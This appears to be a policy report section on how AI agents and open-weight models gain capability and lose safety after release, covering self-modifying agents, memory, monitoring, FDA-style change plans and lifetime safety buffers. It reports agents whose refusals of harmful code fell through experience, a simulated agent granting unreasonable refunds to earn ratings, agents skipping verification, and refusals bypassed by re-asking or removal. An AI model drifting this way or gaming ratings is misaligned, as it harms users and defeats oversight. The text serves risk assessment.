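An agent can also improve the scaffold it runs in. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a simple coding agent built around a frozen model and ran 80 rounds of self-modification. In each round, the system picked an agent from an archive, favouring high scorers with few descendants. That agent read the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and edited its own code to add it. The system tested the new agent on programming tasks and added it to the archive if it could still edit code.

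The best agent's score on the software bugs in SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. Its new features included more precise editing tools and a routine that made several attempts and had a model choose the best. The improvements also worked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Zhang and colleagues had not used in the search. With that model, the original agent scored 19.0% and the evolved one 59.5%.

Picking the best of many agents exaggerates the gain. On 50 tasks from Polyglot, a second programming benchmark, the score rose from 14% to 38%. On the full benchmark it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, so the gain was almost a third smaller.

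The search took about two weeks in an isolated environment, not in a product. Later designs are closer to ordinary use. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while it works on a software problem, so an assessor can't list them in advance.

### When experience makes an agent worse

Giving a system memory often doesn't improve its performance. *XferAgent* (2026) compared several memory methods on 301 tasks from GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 48.2% of them without memory. The paper's own method raised that to 52.2%, but every competing method lowered it.

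Memory can make an agent perform worse when a stored procedure almost fits the new task. *STRATA* (2026) describes an agent in a simulated science laboratory that retrieved instructions for a similar-looking task with the opposite goal. It followed them exactly and scored −100 on a task that an agent without memory solved. Stored facts also go out of date. When Asawa and colleagues reorganised a database halfway through a test, agents often kept relying on what they had learned about its old structure.

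Agents may also stop checking their work as they gain experience. In the experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues, agents with records of past attempts increasingly submitted database corrections without running any queries first. Adding reinforcement learning largely restored this checking.

An assessor therefore can't assume that the experienced agent is the more capable one. The cautious approach is to test it both with and without its memory and use the higher score.

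### Safety drift

Experience can weaken an agent's safe behaviour even if nobody attacks it. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this "misevolution" in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. In their test, a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B did three rounds of ordinary software repairs and saved the strategies it learned. Before this, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With its saved strategies, it refused 54.4%, and the success rate of harmful requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The researchers compared an agent that had saved strategies with one that had none, so part of the drop in refusals may come from having any long block of coding advice in the instructions.

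Models that trained on tasks they had generated themselves became less safe gradually over 200 training steps. But a simulated customer-service agent with memory stayed stable for 50 rounds, then deteriorated sharply by round 60. Between those rounds, it received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. Each check used only ten questions, but the agent's logs support this explanation.

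Simple fixes helped only partly. When the researchers told the coding agent to treat its memories as reference material and decide for itself, refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%. A round of safety training after self-training raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before self-training. A larger capability buffer would not help, because the agent has become more likely to comply with harmful requests but not necessarily more capable of causing harm.

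### A thousand versions of one agent

If a thousand companies use the same agent for three months, their copies will share one set of weights, but each will have its own notes, skills and tools. An assessment of the original agent won't exactly describe any of them, and no single version can represent them all. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) calls the main drawback of learning after release "loss of certification", because every benchmark report and safety review refers to one set of weights.

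Cursor's method creates a different problem. Its users share a checkpoint, so there is a current model to test, but Cursor may replace it after only five hours. During a two-week assessment, Cursor could release 67 more. If each were 0.1 points better at hacking than the last, no ordinary test would detect the individual changes, but the total gain would be almost 7 points. Cursor's release tests check whether a checkpoint has become worse, but a dangerous capability test must also detect improvements. Cursor is also exploring versions tailored to particular organisations, which would combine both problems.

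### Testing agents that have aged

Before releasing an agent, developers can give it months of simulated experience and then test it. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, did this with office assistants for an imaginary medical practice and university registry, each with about 4,000 interactions. They saved a copy of the agent's memory every 200 interactions and tested the agent with each copy on the same 40 requests. The agent could not store anything from these tests, so they did not affect later results. The researchers counted a violation, such as giving one patient another's details, only if the same model without memory had answered safely.

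The requests had to be kept fixed. In a trial with real Enron emails, violations rose even for an agent without memory, because the emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse. With fixed requests, the violation rate still rose as memory grew. It reached 30% to 50% for systems that searched widely through old material, but stayed around 10% to 20% for one that kept only recent material. The researchers warn that their stress-test requests, which had already caused at least one violation in a pilot run, do not show how often violations happen in ordinary use.

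To adapt this design to dangerous capabilities, a developer would have to replace the office requests with hacking tasks, and the office work with the practice a determined attacker would give the agent. This is the most useful remedy before release, because it shows how much of the buffer the agent's experience might use up. However, testers have to guess what customers will teach their agents.

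### Sampling, resetting and monitoring

Testing deployed systems avoids that guess, but a random sample easily misses rare cases. If 100 of the thousand agents have passed an alert threshold, a random sample of 30 will include at least one of them 96% of the time. If only ten have, the chance is 26%, and the developer would need to test about 260 agents to raise it to 95%. The developer would do better to concentrate on agents with the most experience in risky fields such as security. Customers' notes may be confidential, so the tests might have to run on the customer's own system and return only a score.

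Memory limits seem to work better against safety drift than against capability growth. The office assistant that kept only recent material was comparatively safe, but the agents tested by Mirtaheri and colleagues gained about 20 points despite a fixed limit on stored experience. Condensing old notes to save space may even do harm. Al-Tawaha and colleagues found more violations in systems that often retrieved summaries, and *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that repeated summarising can make stored knowledge drift away from the facts.

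Of these remedies, only a full reset makes the old result apply again, because it returns the agent to the state that testers assessed. But customers lose what their agents have learned, and some will save the notes and reload them.

Monitoring could tell a developer when to retest. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that examines the retrieved notes before the model answers. It caught 97% of violations in the medical setting and 98% in the university setting, though its published scores imply that roughly half or more of its alarms were false. *DriftGuard* (2026) neutralises a memory, runs the agent again and measures how its next action and the final outcome change. Both methods look for memories that cause harm. To find new skills, a developer would have to run a short capability test regularly and often, since the customer-service agent changed for the worse within ten rounds.

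### Change control plans for medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has a procedure for approving changes to AI software in advance. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can include a plan describing future changes to a medical device in its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) explains.

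According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan describes the modifications, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assesses their impact. For example, the maker of software that finds tumours in scans might plan to retrain it on images from new machines. The plan could require every new version to find at least 95% of the tumours in a fixed set of scans before any hospital receives it.

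The precedent is useful because the regulator approves a method of change along with the product, so it does not have to examine every version. But the manufacturer in this example knows what it wants to improve, whereas an agent may pick up a dangerous skill that nobody planned. A list of permitted changes would therefore not be enough for dangerous capabilities. The plan would also need a ceiling on what the agent may become able to do. It would have to specify:

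- which parts of the system may change (notes, skills, tools or weights) and what experience they may learn from;
- the highest score that any copy may reach on tests of dangerous capabilities, and the lowest acceptable rate of refusing harmful requests;
- how much experience the developer simulated before release, and therefore how long a deployed agent may learn before a retest or reset;
- which deployed systems the developer will test, how often and with how many tasks;
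- how quickly the developer must freeze, reset or roll back a system that breaches a limit;
- who approves the plan and may inspect the saved memories, checkpoints and test results.

The number of tasks matters more with a thousand systems than with one. In the invented hacking example, the alert threshold was 40%. Suppose all thousand agents have learned from experience and now have a true success rate of 34%, and the developer gives each one 100 tasks. About 120 agents will score 40% or more by luck. Giving every agent 1,000 tasks would nearly eliminate these false alarms, but it would take a million runs. AISI's long hacking runs cost $10 each on average, so a million would cost about $10 million.

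A cheaper approach would be to give every agent 100 tasks, then 1,000 more to those that reach 40%. This would take about 220,000 runs and cost $2.2 million. The first round would miss about 13% of agents whose true rate had risen to 45%, but a second screening with different tasks would reduce that to under 2%.

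## How much more capable do open-weight models become after release?

A developer can screen, freeze or reset agents only while it controls the computers they run on, and it gives up that control when it publishes a model's weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone can download, modify and fine-tune. These freedoms rule out most of the remedies that work for a commercial model.

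### What the developer can no longer do

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that after releasing a model's weights, a developer permanently loses the ability to monitor use, control access, repair safeguards, or withdraw the model. A hosting site can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a significant barrier for casual malicious users. But this doesn't affect copies people already have, and a developer that publishes a corrected version can't make anyone switch to it. The Hugging Face page for *GLM-5.3*, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, shows about 410,000 downloads in one month.

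Refusals don't limit these models for long either. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking a few more times. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, ten tasks that involved writing exploits, and the model refused none. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) adds that anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can remove the refusals it does have.

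The developer can still retest its own copy and may find that a new scaffold has made the model dangerous, but it can do little more than warn people. The growth term in the buffer inequality must therefore cover the model's whole useful life instead of the months until the next test. Some developers try to anticipate this growth by attempting the misuse themselves. OpenAI did so with gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on practical biology questions.

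### The best score for a given amount of pretraining

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines how well a model can perform after post-training, given only the amount of computation used to pretrain it. The paper uses about 5,000 existing test results and adds new tests of roughly 2,400 more open-weight models, covering 2022 to March 2026. Many of these models are fine-tuned versions of a few popular base models.

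For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a curve that rises with computation and then flattens:

boundary score = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + b · log₁₀ C)))

C is the amount of computation used to pretrain the base model. The lowest score on the curve is y₀ and the highest is y₀ + L, and a and b determine where the curve rises and how steeply. The fitting method penalises a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below, so that about 98% of models should fall below the curve.

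The researchers avoided the single best score because it depends on how many people have tried, and some top scores are suspect. One derivative of Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on a set of reasoning puzzles, while the next best derivative of the same model scored 36%.

To see whether the boundary moved, they divided the leaderboard models into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the last in March 2025. They fitted the curve to the models from one period and counted how many models from the next scored above it.

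| Benchmark | Boundary at 10^24 operations | Did it move? |
|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning puzzles) | 70.0% | No |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.4% | No |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge of many subjects) | 56.3% | No |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 53.5% | No |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 82.8% | Slightly |
| MATH Level 5 (competition mathematics) | 53.9% | Yes, upwards |

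"No" means that the share of newer models above the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 2%. Zhang and colleagues tested additional models released up to March 2026, and the old boundaries still held for everything except mathematics. The improvement in mathematics came mainly from models with a lot of pretraining, and smaller models showed little sign of a general rise.

This is the most reassuring evidence available about open-weight models, but it has limits. Even if the boundary is stable, a model that starts far below it can still improve. Raw pretrained models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but well below it in mathematics and instruction-following. The boundary also leaves out the top 2% of models by design. That makes sense for a company planning an ordinary product, but an attacker can pick the best published derivative. None of the six benchmarks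 tests hacking, laboratory work or long tasks with tools.

### Old base models with new training

People keep working on models long after their release. The leaderboard data for January to March 2025 include 23 models built on Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, and 197 built on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

An open-weight model can improve suddenly months after its release, as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B did. Alibaba released the model in September 2024, and the company's own instruction-tuned version solved about a quarter of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. In January 2025, DeepSeek fine-tuned several Qwen and Llama models, including this one, on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its new reasoning model, R1. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B solved 72.6% of the AIME problems, while R1, which is about twenty times larger,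 solved 79.8%. Someone assessing the Qwen model in September could not have measured this improvement, because R1 did not exist yet.

GLM-5.3 is a more worrying case because its gains included better hacking. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 two months later. Both use the same base model, and Z.ai attributes the entire improvement to post-training.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
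|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 54.7% | 62.5% |
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| SWE-Marathon (long software tasks) | 19.4% | 42.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 (command-line tasks) | 4.6% | 28.3% |
| ExploitBench (progress towards working exploits) | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym (exploits in six hours, out of 869 tasks) | 39 | 130 |

These are Z.ai's own figures, but CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on its version of ExploitBench, so the starting point is about right. CAISI's report is dated 8 July, and less than six weeks later the base model it described had more than doubled its score on exploit development. Z.ai wrote that cyber capability had grown faster than it expected.

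The gains have practical consequences. In October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers used GLM-5.3 to create working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users.

The developer did this training with a developer's resources, so an outsider with a few rented chips might not have been able to repeat it. But the June model could evidently be improved far more than its June scores suggested, and anybody with enough money and skill could have started improving it on the day Z.ai published the weights.

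### Does pretraining set a ceiling?

The two kinds of evidence conflict, and the difference seems to depend on the task. Fine-tuning can teach a model to plan, check its work and persist, which helps greatly in mathematics and hacking, but it is a poor way to add thousands of facts the model never learned. GLM-5.3 fits this pattern, as it improved much less on an exam of expert knowledge than on exploits.

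Zhang and colleagues also found that, between the earliest and latest dates in their data, the boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% in mathematics and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Much of this rise is not evidence against a ceiling on how far an old model can improve, because the comparison holds model size fixed but not the amount of pretraining. Epoch AI found that training data per active parameter in open-weight models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, so a recent small model has usually had far more pretraining than an old one.

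A ceiling on knowledge would offer limited protection in biology, where a novice may need obscure facts. A model that lacks information about a protocol can look it up if its scaffold includes a search tool, and a well-funded group can continue the pretraining because the weights are public. Improvement beyond the ceiling is therefore possible but expensive, and the cost would be a much greater obstacle to a lone amateur than to a government.

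Even as a practical limit, the boundary reflects only what people had achieved by March 2026. Zhang and colleagues say a new kind of training method could raise it.

### A margin for the whole lifetime

Suppose post-training techniques improve a released model by a factor of g each year, in compute-equivalent terms, and people use it for T years. If the original tests missed headroom of a factor h, the buffer has to be at least

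lifetime buffer = h × g^T

If pretraining limits the total improvement over the tested score to a factor of c, the buffer never needs to exceed c. The table assumes 2× missed headroom and, in the last column, a ceiling of c = 20.

| Years of use | 2× growth a year | 3× growth a year | 3× growth with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4× | 6× | 6× |
| 2 | 8× | 18× | 18× |
| 3 | 16× | 54× | 20× |
| 5 | 64× | 486× | 20× |

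The growth rates are guesses, because nobody has published a good measurement of how much a fixed model gains per year. The ceiling makes no difference for the first two years but a large one after that, so a developer who doesn't know whether there is a ceiling can't tell whether a five-year buffer should be 20× or 486×.

If a developer retests a closed model every six months, a model with the same headroom and 3× growth a year needs a buffer of only 3.5×, plus an allowance for growth while the developer responds. If the developer's newest models gain 9× in effective compute a year, a 3.5× buffer means acting about seven months before they reach the capability threshold. With a 54× buffer, the developer would have to stop publishing weights about 22 months before the threshold.

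In the invented hacking example, the model could complete 34% of the tasks with good elicitation in January and 45% in July, so its odds of success grew 1.6-fold in six months. If the developer had published the weights in January and the odds had kept growing at that rate, the model would have reached the capability threshold of 60% after about 14 months and scored 89% after three years. If its pretraining had limited it to 55%, it would never have become dangerous by this measure.

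### How far open models trail closed ones

How much a late gain matters depends partly on what else people can download by then. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) matched each open model with the first publicly available closed model to reach its score on a general index. Epoch AI made a similar comparison with its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's measurements of how long a task models can complete. For hacking, the evidence comes from the two governments' tests and from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which used a cyber version of Epoch AI's index.

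| Source | Open model | Skill | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro (best overall, December 2026) | General | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo (best American, December 2026) | General | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Best models since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Best models, September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
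| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The lag is probably longer than the general indexes suggest. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private tests may exaggerate the gap if they run open models through outside providers that degrade them. CAISI saw a similar discrepancy with GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a test CAISI had kept private.

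The lag between open and closed models seems to go up and down with each release rather than steadily shrink. Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind in 2025 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind in November 2026. AISI found a longer lag in hacking, of 6 to 10 months, through most of 2025. There is some evidence for the common view that the gap is closing. According to Mozilla, the length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones, which would eliminate the gap in about 11 months if both rates held.

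These figures all describe open models around the time of their release, with ordinary elicitation. AISI made no special effort to elicit the open models' full capabilities and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Later fine-tuning can further narrow the gap to any particular closed model.

The lag is already shorter than the period for which developers have treated some closed models as needing special safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with precautionary safeguards against biological weapons, and the model scores 143.4 on Epoch AI's index. Two months later, Alibaba published the weights of a Qwen3 model that scores 145.8. The index doesn't measure biology and the two confidence intervals overlap, so the Qwen model may well have been less useful for weapons. But if it was as useful, nobody could make the people running it use filters like Anthropic's.

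### Does a late gain matter if a better model is already public?

One response is to demand a much larger buffer for open-weight models. Another is to release them in stages. The developer first offers the model through its own service, where the developer can still change or withdraw it, and publishes the weights later. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers who can quickly modify a deployment can gather evidence while they are still able to intervene, although this helps mainly with risks that build up gradually.

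Z.ai did something like this with GLM-5.3, holding the weights back for two weeks after launch to run more safety evaluations, as TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reports. Two weeks is enough to find an obvious problem but not to learn what outsiders will be able to do with a model. Epoch AI published the Firefox results about two months after the weights were due. Holding the weights back for six months would reveal much more, but competitors would probably have surpassed the model by the time the company published it.

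The opposing argument is that newer open models overtake old ones so quickly that late gains in the old ones hardly matter. If a released model improves 3× a year while new open models improve 9×, the newest ones are three times ahead of it after one year and nine times ahead after two, so an attacker would download a new model instead. On this view, a developer needs to worry only about growth before someone else publishes an equally capable model, which might take a couple of months.

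The argument is right about most old models, including Llama 2, but it doesn't fit the recent history of GLM very well. On ExploitGym, Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed 70 tasks to GLM-5.2's 39, so a newer model had overtaken GLM-5.2 within weeks. Then GLM-5.3, which uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, completed 130. It has a third as many parameters as Kimi K3, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*. Smaller models matter to attackers even when a better model exists, because attackers can run them cheaply on their own hardware, where no one else can see what they are doing.

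The argument also assumes that other companies will keep publishing stronger weights whatever this one does. If every developer reasons that way, they will all release their weights, and each can justify doing so by citing the others. If governments or companies stopped such releases, the models already released would be the best open-weight models available, and the capabilities they gained after release would matter a great deal.

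People also disagree about whether open models help defenders enough to compensate. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

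*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) sensibly argues to both camps that anyone who claims withholding weights gains time should say whom it delays, what those people could use instead, how much the model would add to their existing abilities, and which defences will be ready by when. A state hacking group may have its own models or stolen access to better ones, so withholding GLM-5.3 might barely slow it down. A small criminal gang that closed providers keep banning has fewer alternatives, so withholding the model could delay it by most of the lag between open and closed models.

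The appropriate safety buffer differs most between developers whose models are ahead of other open models and those whose models are not. If several public models are already as good, a developer can reasonably use a smaller buffer, because its release changes little. A developer releasing the first open model near a dangerous threshold can't argue that a substitute is already available. It should allow for all the capability growth expected over the model's lifetime, and shouldn't assume a ceiling on that growth unless it has evidence of one for the particular skill.
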